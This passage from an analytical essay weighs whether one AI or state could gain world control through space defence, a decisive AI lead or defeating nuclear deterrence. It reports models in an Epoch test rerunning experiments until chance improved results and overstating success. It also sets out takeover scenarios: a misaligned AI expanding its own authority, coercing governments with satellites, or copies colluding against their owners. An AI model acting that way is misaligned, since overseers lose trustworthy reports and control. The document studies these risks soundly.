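| Launch | Destroy a rocket that strays dangerously off course | Whether to launch |

AI has made the most progress in reconnaissance, where there is far more data than people can examine. The US military's Project Maven uses AI to find possible targets in satellite images and other data. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, with about a tenth of the analysts previously needed. People still approved the strikes, but a person who approves hundreds of targets a day has little time to question any of them. An AI adviser's influence can therefore grow without any change in its formal powers.

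Most of the computing for space systems happens on Earth. Frakes and colleagues note that electronics able to withstand the radiation in orbit have limited computing power, so engineers usually develop algorithms on the ground and then upload them. For now, an AI able to run a whole country's space defences would depend on data centres that people can physically access and radio links they can cut.

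US Space Command uses AI as an adviser. In November 2025 it brought more than 70 leaders together in Colorado to work on its 2026 campaign order. Four teams tried three AI tools, which drew on doctrine, manuals and the command's objectives to produce possible plans. Staff then checked the results. Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that one organiser called the process "AI generated, human curated". People remained responsible for the decisions, but the AI had helped shape their options. Earlier in 2025, the command had adopted its first AI strategy, which covers cyber defence and logistics as well as "integrated space fires", the coordinated use of weapons.

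In 2023 the Space Force, the military branch that trains and equips most of the people who operate American military satellites, temporarily stopped its staff from using online generative AI tools because of worries about data security. It has since started to sort its work into tasks that suit AI and tasks that a person should always supervise. Among former officials, Shaw thinks that space suits autonomous machines better than any other military domain. Audrey Schaffer, who used to direct space policy at the White House's National Security Council, expects AI to fight AI in orbit, but wants a person at least on the loop for any decision to destroy something.

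On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command", according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, with the same rank as Space Command. The new command might speed up the use of autonomous weapons, but it would also separate them from the forces that run space operations, whereas a singleton would control both.

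### Who decides for Golden Dome?

Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building, is the closest existing project to an AI in charge of space defence. It would link sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in orbit. The military has not published the design, but General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called the command software its "secret sauce". Nine companies are guiding the software's development. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the first two large tests focused on this software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

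On the same day that Meink revealed the weapons in orbit, Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. This shift makes sense because in a large attack, hundreds of missiles might be within reach of many interceptors. No group of people could decide in a few minutes which interceptor takes which missile, which missiles to leave for later, and which objects are decoys.

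Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and work in the defence industry, think Guetlein left out the most important part. He described a slider between human and machine decisions but did not say who moves it. If officers move it, they are delegating authority to the AI. But if the software can decide for itself that the threat has accelerated, it can increase its own powers, and an enemy that learned what moves the slider might move it on purpose. They found that the contracts awarded so far pay for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototype interceptors by 2028, so the weapons may be ready before anyone has decided who is allowed to fire them.

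Sensors and weapons are of little use when nobody has the authority to act. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish what they were doing, and nobody there had the authority to stop them. Failures like this create pressure to give software standing permission to act. They also suggest that connecting an AI to every sensor and weapon in the country would not be enough to give it control of them, because it would still need permission to use them or a way to act without permission.

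Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* says that the command software might spread from defending the United States to American forces overseas. This would considerably extend one system's reach, though only within one country's armed forces. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that no single large contractor should own the layer that makes decisions, because that would give the company leverage over the government.

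For now, the programme's future depends on funding. Its projected cost is $180 billion, although some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion, and most of the money for 2027 required a new act of Congress. In November 2026 the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with the previous year's funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Congress can stop an AI in this position by refusing to fund it, so the AI would be far from having final authority.

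### China's programmes and the Shenzhen agreement

China has most of the same kinds of systems. It runs the BeiDou navigation satellites, destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, and probably has jammers in orbit. In March 2025 Guetlein, then the Space Force's second most senior officer, said five Chinese satellites had practised controlled manoeuvres around one another, which he compared to dogfighting. At the end of that year China launched two Shijian-29 satellites to test technology for detecting objects in space.

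China is also trying to move AI into orbit. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites that carry AI models and can process data together. The two organisations plan a network of about 2,800. If such networks became powerful enough, an AI could run satellites while relying less on data centres on Earth, though the networks' builders would still need rockets and ground stations to maintain them.

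Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI involved in everything from planning to the control of weapons. The Chinese government says much less in public than the American one about who would approve an attack in space. The Aerospace Force, which took charge of military space operations in 2024, answers to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, so it has a strong reason not to give a machine final authority, though it could still delegate thousands of smaller decisions.

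In November 2026 Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In his own words, these were decisions that "SI" makes, meaning superintelligence (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). In China's broader account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

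Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "involved" is very weak, because an officer who approved a set of rules on Monday would arguably be involved in whatever an interceptor did on Friday. China's phrase is closer to what matters for a singleton, because an AI under human control cannot have final authority. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping such a promise, since a satellite that moves on an officer's orders looks the same from outside as one that moves on an AI's.

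### Companies as controllers

One company, SpaceX, has rockets, the largest satellite fleet and an advanced AI developer. It carried out about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025, and its Starlink network had just over 10,000 active satellites in the spring of 2026, nearly two-thirds of all those in orbit. Starlink satellites already steer away from possible collisions without human approval. SpaceX has also owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, as the International Business Times UK notes.

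Control of Starlink gives its owner power over other people's wars. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. A private citizen had limited a military operation by a state that depended on his satellites. But the US government has power over SpaceX, which needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, launches from American soil, and has the government as one of its largest customers. If SpaceX let Grok run Starlink, the company could still take back control, and the government could compel the company to do so.

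Competitors may reduce this concentration. Schaffer expects the number of very large satellite networks to rise from about four to between 10 and 15 by 2040, as other countries build their own. She expects the difficulty of launching 10,000 satellites to keep the number from reaching 100.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how a state and a company can struggle for control of the same AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by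 two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The same problem would arise with an AI that ran space defences, although the dispute was not about space. The state decides whether to use a model and for what, and it can punish a developer that disagrees. The developer decides how to train the model and which requests it should refuse, and may be able to change it later. The model's behaviour also depends on what it learned, which may differ from what either of them wanted. A general who gives orders through software that a company can alter does not have sole command of it. The court's majority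 was reasonable on that point, even if one objects to how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

A government could solve this part of the problem by taking over the developer, as happens to the leading AI companies in Zweibelson's story. It would then control how the model is trained and used, but not necessarily the model itself, because nobody yet has a reliable way to make a very capable AI pursue exactly the goals its developers intend. Without private owners, leaders who wanted to use the AI against their own citizens would also face one less obstacle.

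### How much power is there in orbit?

A superintelligent AI that took over several hundred commercial satellites, or even a few thousand, probably could not use them to gain lasting control of the world if it had no robots, factories or human followers on the ground. It could easily cause disruption, and it could coerce some people and governments by threatening to cause more disruption or to reveal what it had observed. It might even gain temporary control of a few places that depend heavily on satellites.

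Losing satellite navigation would be expensive, but a rich country could survive it for weeks. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, or less than 2 per cent of its daily output. COVID-19 cost the country roughly $9.6 billion a day. In 2023 the British government estimated that a week without satellite navigation would cost Britain £7.64 billion, or around 15 per cent of its weekly output. The gap between these estimates makes the true cost very uncertain.

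Many services that rely on satellites have backups. Large stock exchanges keep atomic clocks. The better clocks can stay accurate for about eight months without a satellite signal, and cheaper models for about three days. American aviation authorities are keeping 589 radio beacons on the ground so that aircraft can land without GPS. Mobile phone networks are more vulnerable, because many of their base stations depend on satellite timing and lack good clocks. Much of sub-Saharan Africa and many Pacific islands are also much more exposed than other regions, because they receive most of their television by satellite and have few undersea cables. The United States, Europe and East Asia could quickly move most of their communications to cables, so the AI would have the least leverage over the states best able to fight back.

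The AI's position would also weaken over time. People on the ground could shut down or recapture the ground stations, repair the damage and switch to other services. The four countries that have destroyed satellites in tests could do so again, although the harm from debris would make this a last resort. The AI could not build or launch replacements. It would do better to stay hidden and use its satellites to gather intelligence, but then it would be influencing governments rather than ruling them.

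The AI in this scenario does not control military satellites, the systems that matter most to Zweibelson's proposal, because they are much harder to break into than commercial ones. An AI that a government had put in charge of its defences would already control missile warning, interceptors and weapons in orbit, and perhaps launch sites that it could use to replace its losses. The government might also be slow to notice that the AI had stopped obeying it.

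Most of the extra power an AI gained from controlling satellites would come from the systems connected to them. Satellites make forces on the ground more powerful by finding targets, guiding weapons and relaying orders. Together with sensors in the air and under the sea, they might even help an attacker find the hidden missiles and submarines of a second-strike force. An AI that commanded those forces, and the factories and power stations that supply them, could be extremely dangerous even without complete control of space. If it controlled only the satellites, soldiers could enter its ground stations and cut the power.

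## Could one AI gain a decisive lead over everyone else?

An AI, or the people who controlled it, could form a singleton only by becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Nobody is close to that today. The best American AI companies are roughly level, and the best model anyone can download is a few months behind them. A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI began to improve itself much faster than it does now and the leader stopped its discoveries from spreading. AI already speeds up AI research, but people still direct the work, and rivals have kept up so far.

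### The argument for a decisive lead

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. It has four steps:

1. AI progress speeds itself up. Once AI does most AI research, better AI makes the research faster, which produces better AI. If chips or electricity run short, AI helps to design more efficient chips.
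2. One project is ahead when this happens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, on whose forecasts Zweibelson relied, thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from greatly superhuman ones.
3. The lead becomes usable power, such as swarms of drones, missile defences that actually work, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
4. The leader uses that power before others catch up, and shuts down every rival AI project by threats or force.

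The argument depends on all four steps being true. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent.

Once AI automates its own research, the gap in ability between the leader and everyone else can only grow, as the doctrine says, but the gap in time may stay the same. If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader three months later, it stays three months behind however fast progress becomes, though more progress happens in each of those months. To lengthen the delay, the leader has to do something extra, such as buying up the chips the rival needs or sabotaging its data centres.

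The doctrine also assumes that developers will keep control of what they build, in which case a state or company would probably become dominant. If they lost control, the AI itself would have the lead.

### The growth of political units

Another of Bostrom's arguments does not depend on AI. People have organised themselves into larger and larger groups, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also regional alliances and international organisations. He writes that "extrapolation of this trend points to the creation of a singleton".

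The trend is clear over ten thousand years but not over the last hundred. Around 1920 the British Empire held roughly a quarter of the world's land and people, and no state has held as much since. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. International organisations have multiplied, but they are mostly ways for states to cooperate and have little power to stop a member from leaving, as Britain left the European Union in 2020.

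The last step in this trend would also differ from the earlier ones. Many states grew because people united against an outside enemy, or because one ruler conquered another before a third could. A group of states about to unite the whole world would have no outsiders to fear, so some of the pressure that produced large states would be gone.

Bostrom acknowledges that cryptography may hinder a singleton by making it harder for a central authority to watch and control people, and that those who think a singleton would do more harm than good may resist it. But he expects a catastrophic war to increase support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend modestly supports the idea that a singleton will eventually form, but not the idea that an AI will suddenly create one.

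### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's economic output. At present, economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson argues that AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, would change this, because a country could spend its output on making more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which could go towards making still more workers, so the growth rate would rise.

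He represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t). Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy one and a half times as large grows one and a half times as fast. When t reaches 1/(kY0), the bottom of the fraction is zero and output becomes infinite.

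Suppose two trading blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output and have the same k. The table shows what happens as the larger bloc approaches the time when its output becomes infinite in the model.

| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to blow-up | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
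| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes very late. If the larger bloc started out growing at 3 per cent a year, the blow-up would be about 33 years away. When its share reached 86 per cent, its output would take 20 months to double. At 98 per cent, it would take two months.

No real economy could reach the blow-up, because infinite output would need infinite energy and materials. Growth would slow as technology approached its physical limits. Davidson expects the countries behind to catch up after that, unless the leader has already seized something they cannot copy, such as the resources of space. Whether a country could gain a decisive lead therefore depends on how fast its economy can grow before it nears those limits. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and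 if they are right, the model does not apply.

### Trade, copying and broken promises

Davidson considers four objections to his own argument. One is that countries trade, so growth speeds up with the size of a trading bloc rather than the size of a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

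Davidson thinks this is attainable. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to around 70 per cent. An eightfold rise is possible for the ratio between American output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, but not for the American share itself, which is 25 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

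Another obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a country with more than half of world output ending trade, causing every country's output to fall to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so the leader could still outgrow the rest. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It might avoid most of the damage by reducing trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

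This works only if both sides suffer equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 because it lacked a few essential machines, while everyone else's fell only from 40 to 27, the leader's share of the total would drop to 43 per cent and the others would outgrow it. A country would have to become nearly self-sufficient before it could safely try this, and others would probably notice the preparations.

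Davidson is most worried by technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions to others by trade, copying or theft. Copying an invention is much easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, an early "reasoning" model, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed, and Davidson thinks that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers. Robots and phones are even harder to protect, because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

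Technology might spread between countries even more after AGI. American companies would have a huge supply of AI workers, but most of the world's factories and manual labour would be in other countries. The quickest way to make money would be to have the AI tell workers in, say, a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

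Davidson sees two ways that could happen. A group of allies might shut out authoritarian rivals, as the United States has begun to do with its controls on chip exports. Or a small group might seize power and use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and then nobody inside the country could insist on selling. An AI that escaped its makers and ran the economy for itself would be in the same position. His model therefore applies much better to a dictatorship or an AI in power than to a democracy with competing companies.

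His last objection is about precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on until two people are left. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that some people would take the risk, that a shared ideology or AI-enforced promises might hold a group together, and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The objection is a real problem for alliances, but much less of one for an AI whose copies all want the same thing.

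A single company would find it harder to gain a decisive lead. Suppose one had a monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of robots and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. Davidson originally expected a doubling to take about a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might first improve its own software far beyond AGI. The government would also have strong reason to step in.

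### Is AI speeding itself up?

AI is improving very quickly at the kinds of work that AI research requires. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mainly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

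A shrinking doubling time would be the sign that AI was speeding itself up, because a constant one would mean that progress was fast but its pace was steady. The doubling time has shrunk since early 2025, when METR put it at seven months. But companies have also spent far more on chips and staff since then, so AI may not be the whole cause.

METR tried to separate these causes by sending staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at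 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress would become explosive only if each improvement sped up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. A company that became permanently twice as fast, with no further acceleration, would make two years of progress every year. The work that people still do also limits the speed. If AI did three-quarters of the research instantly, the remaining quarter would keep progress from becoming more than four times as fast.

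People still do some of the most important work in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better numbers, and their write-ups overstated their success.

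Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still did not match it. This is only one test, and people chose a successful paper as the standard, so it may understate how useful AI is. But METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

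These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's speed without having any good ideas of its own. The first step described in the argument has therefore begun, but the loop still depends on people. That could change within a year or two if AI learns to choose worthwhile research questions as well as it now writes code.

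### How big are the leads?

The leading companies are very close together. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 was closer to the top than it had been since February. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in November OpenAI's next model matched Anthropic's on the same index.

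In 2023 Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That could still happen, but it has not so far, which is evidence against at least one version of the argument that one AI could gain a decisive lead.

METR finds that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, compared with 1.4 times when it includes every developer. At those rates, Anthropic would pull ahead of the others each year by at least six months of progress at the earlier rate. But METR says the difference could also arise because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do. These explanations are more likely than a growing lead, because the scores in October and November were close.

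Countries and companies outside this group depend more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, and Mantell and Stewart put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, reports eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which developers cannot train for.

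A lead that is harmless today could become dangerous without getting any longer, because its value depends on the speed of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, for instance 48 hours rather than 27. This is useful in business, but nobody could conquer the world with it. If AI research sped up until horizons doubled every month, a model three months ahead could handle tasks 8 times as long, and one nine months ahead could handle tasks 512 times as long. This calculation is rough because it combines delays on one test with doubling times on another. Also, a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as powerful.

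Real leads might be larger than public ones because companies have internal models that are better than those they sell. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that much of the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when one counts these models. A company that used its best model privately for six months before releasing it would be about nine months ahead of the best open-weight model, rather than the three months based on public models. Rivals that also keep their weights closed probably have private models too, so the company's lead over them might not change.

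The leader could also have an advantage in computing power. A state that downloads a model doesn't get the chips to run it. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it can run only a tenth as many copies, and the leader could use its extra copies to look for the next improvement. This advantage would probably last longer than any secret, because chip factories take years to build and a file takes only seconds to copy.

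Anthropic's refusal to publish METR's evidence suggests that Davidson was partly wrong about diffusion. He expected that only a government could stop it, because companies compete to sell. In practice, companies sell their models' output and try hard to hide how they made the models, but their competitors have kept up anyway.

### From better AI to usable power

An AI can be far ahead in research and still have no new weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, because human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total intellectual work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. But the paper forecasts uneven progress, fastest in mathematics and computing and slowest wherever research needs expensive or lengthy experiments.

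Most weapons need experiments and factories. The US Space Force expects prototype interceptors for Golden Dome by 2028, and a lead of a few months would end before even a brilliant AI could build thousands of them. Cyberattacks need neither, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to matter. The leading AI might disable its rivals' data centres and so extend its lead. It would still have to overcome armed forces that do not depend on those data centres, and nuclear weapons might deter it from trying.

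Some writers reply that small groups with only a modest advantage have often defeated much larger ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. Cortés won largely by allying with peoples the Aztecs had subdued, and Pizarro exploited a civil war. An AI with few resources of its own might similarly win by persuading some people to fight others.

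The essay collects only successes, so its examples show that a small force can win, but not how often it does. The Mapuche of southern Chile are a counterexample. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had been a servant of the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and had learned how the Spanish used horses. In 1553 he led an army that defeated and killed Valdivia, and most of the Mapuche stayed independent for another three centuries. The Spanish had the same advantages as in Peru, but the Mapuche had time to copy them. Spain and Portugal did not become singletons either, because the Dutch, English and French soon had similar ships and guns.

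### Hanson and Drexler's case for many systems

Robin Hanson made the best-known case against a decisive lead in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that economic growth comes from many small innovations in many places rather than from a few great insights. Farming and industry made the world economy grow much faster, yet neither let one town or company take over, because others copied, traded and caught up. An AI project trying to outdo everyone else alone would have to match the combined efforts of the whole world economy.

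Yudkowsky replied that trade did not protect chimpanzees from humans. Human brains are built much like theirs, but a fairly small difference in design let humans take over the planet, and other species could not copy or buy that advantage. He thought an AI able to redesign itself might gain a similar lead over people.

Events since then have given each of them some support. Hanson was right that progress would depend on many accumulated improvements and vast resources, and that several developers would stay close in ability. But he expected AI to consist of many specialised tools from different suppliers. Instead, a few companies sell general models that write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, which concentrates ability much more than he predicted. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks, because chimpanzees had no way to study the human advantage, whereas a rival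 laboratory can hire the people who created the leader's advantage.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued instead that AI could automate research, including AI research, without anyone building a single superintelligent agent. One system might propose designs, another might test them and a third might look for dangers, each with a limited task and no plans beyond it. People could get all the benefits of superintelligence from these "services", he argued, and use some of them to check the others. Bostrom had earlier cited Drexler's 1980s book *Engines of Creation* to support the idea that a breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead.

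The usual reply is that customers want agents. A company would rather hand over a whole project than supervise each part, so developers compete to build models that can complete longer tasks alone. A collection of services that plans, acts and corrects itself may also behave much like a single agent.

Drexler's proposal would also do little to stop a state from dominating others. A government that owned all the best services could use them to overpower its rivals, and would then be the singleton itself. How well the proposal protects against an AI singleton depends on whether the services are independent. Five models from competing companies would be harder to unite than a million copies of one model. The copies would share the same training and goals, and might cooperate against their owners as easily as if they were a single machine.

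## Could nuclear-armed rivals stop it?

Nuclear-armed states can probably prevent a singleton for as long as they keep second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and be fired in return. A state or an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to destroy those weapons, intercept them, or stop anyone from giving the order to fire. It would also have to be almost certain of success. Nobody can do this today. Very rapid progress in AI might make it possible, and rivals might act before they know whether it will, either by sabotaging the leading AI project or by agreeing with its owner to slow down.

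### Why a technological lead is not enough

For most of history, an attacker had to defeat a country's army before it could inflict mass harm on the country's people. Nuclear missiles removed that step. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays produced with the research institute RAND, the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea, for example, has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it far too dangerous to invade.

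He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more. A would-be singleton is poorly placed to win such an auction because it demands what governments care about most, their independence.

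A would-be singleton has to prevail against every nuclear-armed rival, because it cannot leave even one independent state with the power to destroy it. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If the United States tried to form a singleton, it would have to disarm the other eight or persuade them to submit, but most of the debate considers only Russia and China. An AI that had escaped its makers would face all nine arsenals, unless it had already taken command of one.

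Deterrence may work less well against such an AI than against a government. Leaders fear losing their cities and their own lives. A misaligned AI might accept the loss of every city as long as enough data centres, power stations and factories survived. It would still have good reason to avoid a large nuclear war, which would destroy many of those too. But its enemies would have to guess what it valued. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation the way people are.

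### Finding every weapon

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might defeat a second-strike force in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast. An attacker could destroy all the weapons before they are fired, cut the links between leaders and weapons, or shoot down the missiles after launch. AI could help with all three, but the defender has countermeasures.

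| Target | How AI might help the attacker | How the defender might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine data from many sensors to pick out faint traces | Use decoys, jam sensors, patrol in guarded waters |
| Missiles on trucks | Search satellite images much faster than people can | Build dummy launchers, hide real ones under netting |
| Command networks | Find and exploit flaws in software | Isolate the networks, keep spare ones, issue orders in advance |
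| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and identify decoys | Fire more missiles, or deliver weapons by other means |

Many of these responses are cheap, and a country does not need AI as good as its rival's to hang netting over a road. AI can also help to deceive an attacker. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other purposes.

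The attacker's main problem is that even a few surviving weapons may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and its enemy has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of them. On average three would survive, and if the chances are independent, there is only a 5 per cent chance that none would. Missing a single submarine could be worse, since a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

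Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for a commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone. A cyberattack might delay retaliation, but the attacker would then have to find and destroy the weapons before the defender repaired the damage.

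Nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right on the first attempt. Intelligence also cannot replace missing information. For example, if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a locked room, no AI outside the room can know the result until the orders go out.

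Strategists disagree about how complete a disarming attack would need to be. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be almost useless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so destroying even part of an enemy's arsenal is worthwhile. Five surviving warheads would deter most elected governments from trying to conquer the world, but might not deter a dictator or an AI willing to lose five cities.

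Political restraint might also fail. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war. An AI might not share that reluctance. But Winter-Levy points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban despite an overwhelming technological advantage, so an AI that disarmed its rivals might still be unable to rule them.

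How well deterrence holds depends on whether AI gives the attacker new abilities faster than defenders can respond. New fleets of satellites or underwater sensors would be visible for years before they were ready. But a sudden improvement in the analysis of existing intelligence might stay secret, and the defender might not know that its weapons had become easier to find and needed to be moved. This partly happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to make a first strike safe. A breakthrough by an AI much better than today's could give an attacker a larger advantage, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion.

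### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

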